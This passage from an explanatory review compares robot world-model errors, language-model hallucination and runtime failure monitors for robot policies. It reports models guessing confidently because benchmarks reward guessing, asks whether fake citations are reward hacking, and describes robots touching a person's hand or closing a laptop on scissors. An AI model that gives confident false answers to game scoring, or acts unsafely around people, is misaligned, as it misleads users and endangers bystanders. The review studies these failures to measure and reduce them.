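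Xu and colleagues compared the predicted final image of a real robot arm picking up and moving a cup with recordings of a success and a failure. Before the repair, the prediction for a failing action looked more like the success in 27 of 30 cases. This happened in 10 cases with one repaired model and 12 with another.

The kind of failure data made a large difference. In a matched comparison, altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successful and failing actions, while the same number of new failures by the policy itself produced a gap of only 0.014. This supports the researchers' idea that a model learns more from seeing different actions lead to different outcomes from the same starting point. But the better predictions did not make the robot more successful. Its average success rate on the simulated tasks was 96.6% with the altered data and 96.8% without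 it.

False successes also inflate the results of policy tests. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks look easier than they were on the real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses two example policies to show that such errors can cause large gaps between predicted and observed success rates. In *ProWorld* (2026), the line fitted to the results gives a predicted success rate of about 26% for a policy that succeeds in 10% of real attempts. Adding failures to the training data lowered that prediction to about 19%.

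### Selecting the most overrated action

Even if a model's errors average zero, a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value will tend to pick an overrated one. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose every candidate grasp has a 50% chance of success, but each prediction of that chance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 candidates, the highest prediction will be about 75% on average. A planner that picks the grasp with the highest prediction will still succeed only half the time.

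In this case the choice itself does no harm, because all the grasps are equally good. Now add one familiar grasp that has a 70% chance of success and that the model predicts exactly. The planner should always choose it, but an unfamiliar grasp needs to be overrated by only 20 points to win:

| Unfamiliar grasps | Average highest prediction among them | Chance that the planner picks one | Actual success rate |
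|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 70% |
| 10 | 65% | 21% | 66% |
| 100 | 75% | 90% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 82% | almost 100% | 50% |

A larger search makes the planner more confident and less successful. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give an approximate formula for the overestimate when $N$ candidates are about equally good and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors:

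$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

For 100 candidates and $\sigma = 10$ points, the formula gives 30 points, slightly more than the 25 in the example. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates counts towards $\sigma$. The formula also assumes a fixed set of candidates. Many planners instead draw new candidates near the best-scoring ones so far, which can lead them further into a region where the model is wrong.

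Jia and colleagues looked for this effect in planners that predict image features instead of pixels. For each failure, they checked whether the planner scored a known solution better than the candidates it had tried. If it did, the planner had not searched well enough. Poor search explained 17 of 20 failures in Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block.

In Metaworld, a set of simulated arm tasks, the known solution never got the best score. In one case, the model predicted that the chosen action would open a door, but the door stopped halfway. Applied to the real final image, the same score rated a randomly chosen success better than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, compared with only 54% on predicted images. The errors therefore came from the predictions rather than the scoring rule.

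Searching four times as many candidates clearly helped only where the planner had missed good actions. On Metaworld, averaging the actions of 30 similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Kim and colleagues also found that the value of a larger search depends on the training data. Scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 when 5% of the recordings showed something other than the usual action, but more candidates did not help when only 0.5% did.

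### How well do generated tests match real robots?

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, reports one of the largest comparisons between generated video and real trials. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to follow a robot's planned movements and show the scene from four cameras. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot then attempted five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, in generated video and in reality. People judged the eight-second clips. Including further tests in altered scenes, the study had over 1,600 real trials.

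The generated tests ranked the eight versions accurately, although the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The team also tested the best version with new backgrounds, extra objects on the table and unfamiliar objects to pick up. The tests correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most. In one clip, the robot went for a banana when told to pick up a pink brush. In some clips, the video model itself made errors, such as making an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

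The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated clip, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

Other groups have made similar comparisons. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement, for six general-purpose policies.

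| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation with real results | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 versions of a policy, 5 tasks, 80 combinations of scene and instruction | Strong; 0.86 for one version in altered scenes | Predicted success too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 real sessions each | 0.983 | Almost none in the ranking |
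| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of policy and task | 0.95 | Predicted success too high for weak policies |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy | 0.88 | Some failures appear as successes |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 policies, 3 tasks, 5 real and 11 generated runs of each | Higher than with an earlier model | Predicted performance too high |

High correlations can hide large errors. If four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real attempts, and the predictions are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the weakest policy looks more than twice as good as it is. Several studies also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. This is calculated by finding, for each policy, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the predictions rank in the wrong order relative to it, then averaging these differences. Swapping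 two policies therefore counts much more if their real success rates differ by 40 points than if they differ by one.

The 0.983 also comes from an easier test. The world model received the actions each policy had taken in the real session, so the policy never responded to a generated image. A bad frame could mislead GPT-5, which judged the clips, but it couldn't change the policy's next action. In the DeepMind tests, the policy did respond to the generated images.

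Agreement also depends on the world model and its settings. On the 12 pairs in *ProWorld*, an earlier model, Ctrl-World, had a correlation of only 0.33 with real success rates. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares two robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA. With sampling cut to two denoising steps, Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some world models, although OpenVLA performed better in reality. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because a developer who tests many versions and keeps the one with the best predicted score will tend to pick an overrated one.

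A world model can correctly predict how often a robot's policy succeeds and still show the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies failed in seven world models with how they failed in simulators and on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the policy grasped a cloth and dropped it, but the generated clip showed it trying to pick up the basket. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who saw only the clip would try to improve how the policy chooses its target instead of how it grips.

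The researchers also looked for small changes to a simulated scene that made a policy's success rate fall. In 95.2% of comparisons on one set of two-armed tasks, the world models understated the fall. A policy can therefore look safe in a generated test where a basket is slightly out of place, but fail when someone moves the real basket.

### Gaps in the training data

Hansen and Wang argue that most of these errors occur where training data are scarce. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on simulated tasks ranging from robot arms to video games. Besides ignored actions, they found two kinds of error. In a *perceptual hallucination*, the autoencoder misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data. In a *scene-diverging hallucination*, an impossible event occurs later in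 the clip, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They propose three warning signals that need no correct answer for comparison:

- **Re-encoding error.** A program turns the predicted latent $\hat z$ into a picture and encodes that picture again. The distance $\lVert \hat z - \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{D}(\hat z))\rVert$ is large if the picture is unlike anything the autoencoder has learned to represent.
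- **Instability.** The predicted clean frame keeps changing during the later sampling steps, much as in Aithal and colleagues' test for faulty images.
- **Disagreement.** Different random starts lead to different predictions for the same action.

Fast movement raises all three signals, so the researchers divide each one by the typical amount of movement in the task. On 9,000 test clips, each signal's correlation with prediction error was about 0.80 in absolute value. This is strong evidence that the signals can identify inaccurate clips, but not that they identify the errors that change decisions. For example, a model's predictions may agree perfectly with one another even if they show every failed grasp succeeding.

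Drawing training examples equally from all tasks, instead of mostly from those with long recordings, improved the predicted clips and made them depend more on the action. The researchers then used the re-encoding error to guide data collection for ten new tasks. The program proposed several sequences of actions, predicted the result of each, and carried out the one for which the error indicated the most hallucination. The new recordings so covered situations that the model handled badly.

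The table compares this method with other ways of collecting 50 runs per task. Picture quality is measured relative to repeating the last known frame, and the task scores come from a planner using the model.

| New training data | Picture quality | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions with high predicted hallucination | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
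| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

Using predicted hallucinations to guide data collection gave about 90% of the score reached with expert or human data, without needing an expert. Data from random actions made the pictures far better but did not improve the task score. With only three test episodes per task, the small differences in score could be due to chance.

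These results suggest that better coverage reduces hallucinations, but the researchers trained only one size of model and used no real robots. Kim and colleagues found a different method of collecting data more effective. With 300 new clips of block pushing, collecting data where the model was most uncertain led to a regret of 0.38, the same as recording more of the usual behaviour. Collecting the actions that were rarest in the existing data reduced regret to 0.30, and spreading the clips evenly over all actions reduced it to 0.31. They argue that a generator can be confident about actions it has never seen, so its uncertainty doesn't reliably show what data is missing. The two studies measured uncertainty on different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, counting the actions in the recordings is a simple check that doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

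## How do these errors differ from language-model hallucinations when outputs guide action?

A wrong frame from a world model, like a wrong sentence from a language model, matters only if it changes what a robot or a developer does next. If a language model writes that a full mug of coffee is empty, the coffee spills only if someone believes the sentence and turns the mug over. When a robot policy makes an error, the motors carry it out whether or not anyone believes it. This affects how much time people have to notice the error and whether they can undo it. The causes of the errors also differ, though less than the consequences.

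### Why language models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays don't, so knowing a million of them doesn't help to predict another. The researchers turn this into a bound by comparing generation with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the examples in this task are valid texts and half are random errors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. A language model can do the task if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share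 of examples it then misjudges, the share of errors in its own output is

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones will therefore write wrong ones. The second term is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability the training data gives them. Ordinary training keeps it small, since otherwise the model could lower its training loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

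To estimate how many birthdays a model can't know, the researchers use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements would concern someone new. A model that matches the data gives dates for such people just as often, and nearly all of them are wrong. If $\text{sr}$ is the share of these one-off facts among $N$ training examples and $K$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with at least 99% probability

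$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Kalai and colleagues summarise this as an error rate of at least 20%, but the guaranteed minimum comes close to 20% only with a lot of data. With $\delta = 0$, it is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. It doesn't explain "The mug is empty", because the photograph shows the coffee. A model can also make errors because it is poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because language models process tokens rather than letters. For questions about pictures, Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark that separates errors where expectations learned from text override the image from errors where the model misreads the image. Either could produce the false sentence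 about the mug.

### Tests that reward guessing

The bound applies to a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to make it more helpful and accurate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Suppose a user asks when the blue mug was made, and nothing in the photograph shows it. On a test that counts only correct answers, "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Developers who choose the highest-scoring model will therefore tend to choose one that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

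"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), measures how often four models gave wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The models first answered without extra instructions. In a second condition, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The paper reports the share of correct answers and that share minus the share of wrong ones, from which the shares of wrong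 answers and abstentions can be calculated.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with consistency check | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

All four models now have successors, and the rates apply to obscure questions, not to ordinary conversation. The consistency check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower error rate than GPT-5 mainly because it answered less often. Both models were wrong a little under half the time when they answered.

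Stating the penalty in the question was not enough by itself. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than they would have scored by always answering "I don't know".

### Is the scoring or the network to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better scoring can't remove the cause of false answers. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text, and its probabilities reflect which words usually occur together rather than which claims are true. They conclude that only an outside program can prevent false answers. Their program compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails this check. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests.

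An outside check is useful wherever such a store exists. Kalai and colleagues would agree, since their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a database with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". But a model that has to continue the text can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov object that a model has no internal signal for when to output "I don't know".

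Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found such a sign in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model wrote anything, they took its score for the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, this difference was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for chance. The models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour an answer act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small extra network that used the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often.

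So these models contain usable information about what they can't answer, contrary to the structural argument, but the experiment doesn't show that scoring is why they fail to use it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. Their SimpleQA test shows that accuracy scores discourage developers from adding a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the models learned to guess because of those scores. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), researchers still disagree about how training on human feedback affects hallucination.

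A third position is that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This seems right in principle, but a model that abstained often enough to avoid all errors might be of little use.

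### The mug in four media

Whether a system can abstain turns out to be one of the clearest differences between language models and the other generators.

| | Text | Image | Video | Robot action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "The mug is empty" | A six-fingered hand lifts the mug | The handle passes through the fingers | The gripper closes on air beside the mug |
| Checked against | A source or the facts | The prompt, a source image or real data | The same, plus physical behaviour over time | The scene during the movement, and the goal |
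| Form of output | Discrete tokens | Usually continuous | Usually continuous | Tokens or continuous numbers, but always a continuous movement |
| Typical cause | Missing facts, misread context, rewards for guessing | Too smooth a score, parts drawn separately | Not settled; probably appearance learned better than physics | Unfamiliar states, misleading cues, unsafe actions between safe ones |
| Can the model abstain? | Yes, in words | Rarely; another program can withhold the image | Rarely; another program can withhold the clip | Rarely; another program can stop the robot |
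| Who can notice? | Someone who can see the mug or the photograph | Anyone who counts the fingers | An attentive viewer, sometimes only with measurements | A sensor or a bystander, often within a second |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until someone acts on it | Yes, until someone relies on it | Yes, until someone relies on it | Sometimes: a robot can repeat a grasp but not unspill coffee |

A photograph doesn't change, so a sentence that describes it correctly stays correct. But a robot's movement can become wrong while the robot is carrying it out, for example if someone slides away the mug it is reaching for.

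A continuous output can be slightly wrong and still work. For example, a gripper that stops two millimetres from the intended position may still lift the mug. A language model that picks the wrong word from "full" and "empty" has no such margin, because no word lies halfway between them. But continuous outputs can also fall between two good answers, as when a policy that could pass an obstacle on either side steers into it. Discrete outputs avoid that particular error, though they can still combine correct parts into something invalid, like the rows of brackets that broke their rule.

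Part of Kalai and colleagues' account of causes extends beyond text. Their bound assumes only that a model learns a distribution with valid and invalid outputs, so it applies to any network design. An image generator asked to draw the mug on a particular stranger's desk lacks an arbitrary fact, as does a language model asked for a stranger's birthday or a robot that has to fetch a mug from one of two closed cupboards. A sixth finger on a generated hand fits a different category of theirs, models that represent a pattern badly, because the number of fingers does follow a pattern.

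The argument about scoring also applies to robots. LIBERO and similar benchmarks report the share of attempts that succeed, so a policy that stops because it can't find the mug scores zero, the same as one that knocks the mug off the table. Developers who select policies by this score have no reason to prefer the one that stops.

Even with better scoring, abstaining would be harder for a policy than for a language model. The policy's training demonstrations mostly show completed tasks, so they contain few examples of giving up. Stopping is also an action, and it isn't always safe. A robot arm that stops while tilting a full mug may pour out the coffee.

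The last two rows depend on who can check the output before it has an effect. A user who can see the mug will notice the false sentence at once, but a blind user who asked because they couldn't see it may not. People can inspect a picture or a clip for as long as they like before they use it, whereas a robot's error may go unnoticed until it spills coffee on someone.

### When the world responds

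Language models and policies can both build on their own earlier mistakes, but a policy's next input also shows the result of its last action. After the empty grasp, the next camera image shows the mug still on the table, and a policy that uses this image can move 20 centimetres to the right and try again. If a language model writes "The mug is empty", nothing in its next input contradicts the statement unless a user objects or the model processes the photograph again.

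A language model can check some of its work before it answers. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out. This works only if the input contains the answer. Reasoning can't tell a model a birthday it doesn't know, whereas a robot that doesn't know which cupboard holds the mug can open one and look.

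Feedback helps a robot only if its policy has learned how to recover and there is still time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It ran OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ on simulated tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy after every action chunk. It then restarted from these states 128,340 times, with small random disturbances to the arm. In some restarts the policy continued, and in others a fixed script paused the arm, lowered it and opened the gripper if it was closed, and then pulled the arm back. *RESCUE* counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate gave at least a 50% chance of success in the time left.

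One failed run was last recoverable after 48 steps and could no longer be recovered after 56. At 20 steps per second, the chance to rescue it disappeared within 0.4 seconds, far less time than a person reading a false sentence has to catch the error.

On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures contained a state from which the policy was likely enough to succeed by continuing. In the other 52, it did poorly even from the earlier saved states, which suggests that the scene was too hard for it, not that one late mistake spoiled the run. When the script was also available, 34 of the 66 contained a recoverable state. In many cases, then, camera feedback was not enough but a crude outside intervention would have helped.

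### Alarms for robot policies

To intervene in time, a robot needs a *runtime monitor*, a program that tracks the policy and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the first four signals in the table below. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks for erratic changes in a policy's actions and separately uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

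| Signal | How the monitor obtains it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of movement | Counts action chunks since the gripper last moved more than 1 cm between checks | A smooth movement to the wrong place |
| Abrupt commands | Averages the change between successive commands over 16 steps | A smooth movement to the wrong place |
| Disagreement | Samples eight actions for the same observation and measures their spread | An error that all samples share |
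| Internal activity | Uses a network trained to predict failure from the policy's internal features | Failures unlike those in its training data |
| Task progress | Asks a vision-language model whether the actions are solving the task | Failures too fast for the model to judge |
| Predicted result | Forecasts how the scene will look after the action and estimates the risk | Results that it forecasts wrongly |

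The grasp on air is a hard case for the first three. The arm moves smoothly, and if the policy has learned to reach for the mug's usual place, all eight samples may go there. The consistency check for language models has the same weakness, because two identical wrong answers pass it.

A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of failures for which it raises an alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs that it interrupts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors to a target false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, if only one attempt in 20 fails, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, just as a filter for rare faulty images also discards many good ones. Combining detectors can make this worse, since two that each interrupt 5% of successful runs may together interrupt up to 10%. The Sentinel paper reports low overall false-alarm rates for its two detectors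 but gives a similar warning about combining them.

A monitor's detection time also means little without its detection rate. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which reads a policy's internal activity, defines detection time as the average time until the alarm, counting only failed runs in which the monitor raises one. A monitor that misses nine failures out of ten but catches the tenth early would therefore have a short detection time. Even an early alarm is useful only if it comes before the last recoverable state.

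*RESCUE* rated the monitors as acceptable in 61 of 75 verdicts based on the usual measures of detection and timing. But when it calculated the losses from acting on the alarms, none of 15 comparisons showed a monitor to be better than letting every attempt run to its end.

### When stopping costs more than it saves

The usual response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Stopping a run that would have failed anyway saves some time. Stopping one that would have succeeded costs a reset and another attempt. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the detection rate, $S$ the average saving from stopping a failure early and $K$ the average cost of a false alarm. In this simplified form of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' formula, a monitor pays for itself only if its false-alarm rate is below

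$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{K}.$$

Suppose one attempt in seven fails, a perfect monitor detects every failure at once, each early stop saves a fifth of the time a reset takes, and each false alarm requires one reset. The monitor then saves time overall only if it raises false alarms on less than $\frac16 \times \frac15 \approx 3.3\%$ of successful attempts. For the policies and tasks in the study, this limit was 2.0% to 3.3%, even for a monitor that detects every failure immediately. One of the real monitors, set to the 5% target, led to about one extra reset for every 12 completed tasks.

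These figures measure only time in a simulator, where dropping something breaks nothing. If stopping early prevents damage equivalent to ten resets, the limit in the example rises above 100%, so stopping would be worthwhile however many false alarms the monitor raised. The study gives good reason not to judge a monitor by its detection scores alone, but it doesn't show that a robot working near people should do without a monitor.

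But stopping can also cause harm. An arm that freezes with the mug above the table is probably safe, but one that freezes while pressing the mug against someone's hand is not. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision. Fixed recovery movements can also make things worse. The script in *RESCUE* helped OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus but lowered the chance of recovery in other conditions. Lowering the arm and opening the gripper is sensible above a table, but beside the table's edge it could drop the mug on the floor. The safe response depends on what the robot is holding and what is nearby, so a monitor that only detects errors leaves much of the problem unsolved.

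### Language models also act

A language model's text can trigger actions. Suppose a language model controls a coffee machine and has instructions to refill empty mugs. If it receives a photograph of a full mug, writes "The mug is empty" and sends the command to pour, coffee spills onto the table. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that tool calls and transactions can amplify a language model's errors in this way.

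This is a strong objection to drawing the line between text and other media. The last two rows of the table depend mostly on whether someone checks an output before it takes effect. A generated movement that an engineer reviews on a screen is closer to advice than the command to the coffee machine is. Some robot policies are also built on language models and write their commands as tokens, so the same network could produce either the sentence or the grasp.

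When a person acts on a language model's text, that person can prevent harm from its errors only by checking it first. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real. The language model only produced text, but the lawyers treated it as finished work.

Some differences remain between software agents and robots. A program can usually wait between steps, so its designers can have it ask for confirmation before it pays a bill. A moving robot arm can't pause for a minute while someone approves its next move without changing what happens next. Software can also save earlier versions of a file and restore them, which isn't possible with a broken mug. Saved versions don't help when an agent sends an email or transfers money, since both may be impossible to recall.

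Software agents get feedback too, but its quality varies. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent has to click a "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". It tries to click "Submit" anyway, an error that a website can report immediately. The robot's empty grasp is similar, because the camera shows that the mug has not moved. If the agent instead confirmed a payment to the wrong person, the page would probably show a success message, and the agent's next input would seem to confirm that the payment was correct.

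### One word for several failures

Kalai and colleagues use the word "hallucination" but note that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. A more practical complaint is that the word doesn't specify which part of a system failed. Liu and colleagues distinguish a false belief about the environment, a poor plan based on correct beliefs, and an ignored instruction. They want to reserve "hallucination" for the first.

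The grasp on air could have any of the three causes. The policy may have misjudged the mug's position, located the mug correctly but chosen a movement that can't reach it, or repeated a habitual movement regardless of the instruction. The first calls for better perception, the second for better planning, and the third for training on scenes where the instruction changes which movement is correct.

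A developer could partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the mug moves 10 centimetres and the grasp moves with it but still misses by the same distance, the policy is probably misjudging position. If the arm still goes to the mug's old position, the policy is probably repeating a learned movement. If it reaches for the blue mug even when told to lift a red one beside it, it is ignoring the instruction. These tests show what a policy responds to without requiring anyone to decide whether a network that turns images directly into motor commands has beliefs.

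The line Liu and colleagues draw between hallucinations and other errors is not entirely clear. Their formal definition counts any observable false claim as a hallucination, whatever its cause, but the explanation that follows also excludes errors that arise because training rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. An invented birthday is therefore a hallucination under the definition but may not be one under the explanation. This matters because Kalai and colleagues use the word for exactly such guesses.

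Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to abandon a word already so common, and they are probably right. For agents, they suggest scoring separately whether the agent's claims match the environment, whether its actions are valid and whether it completes the task.
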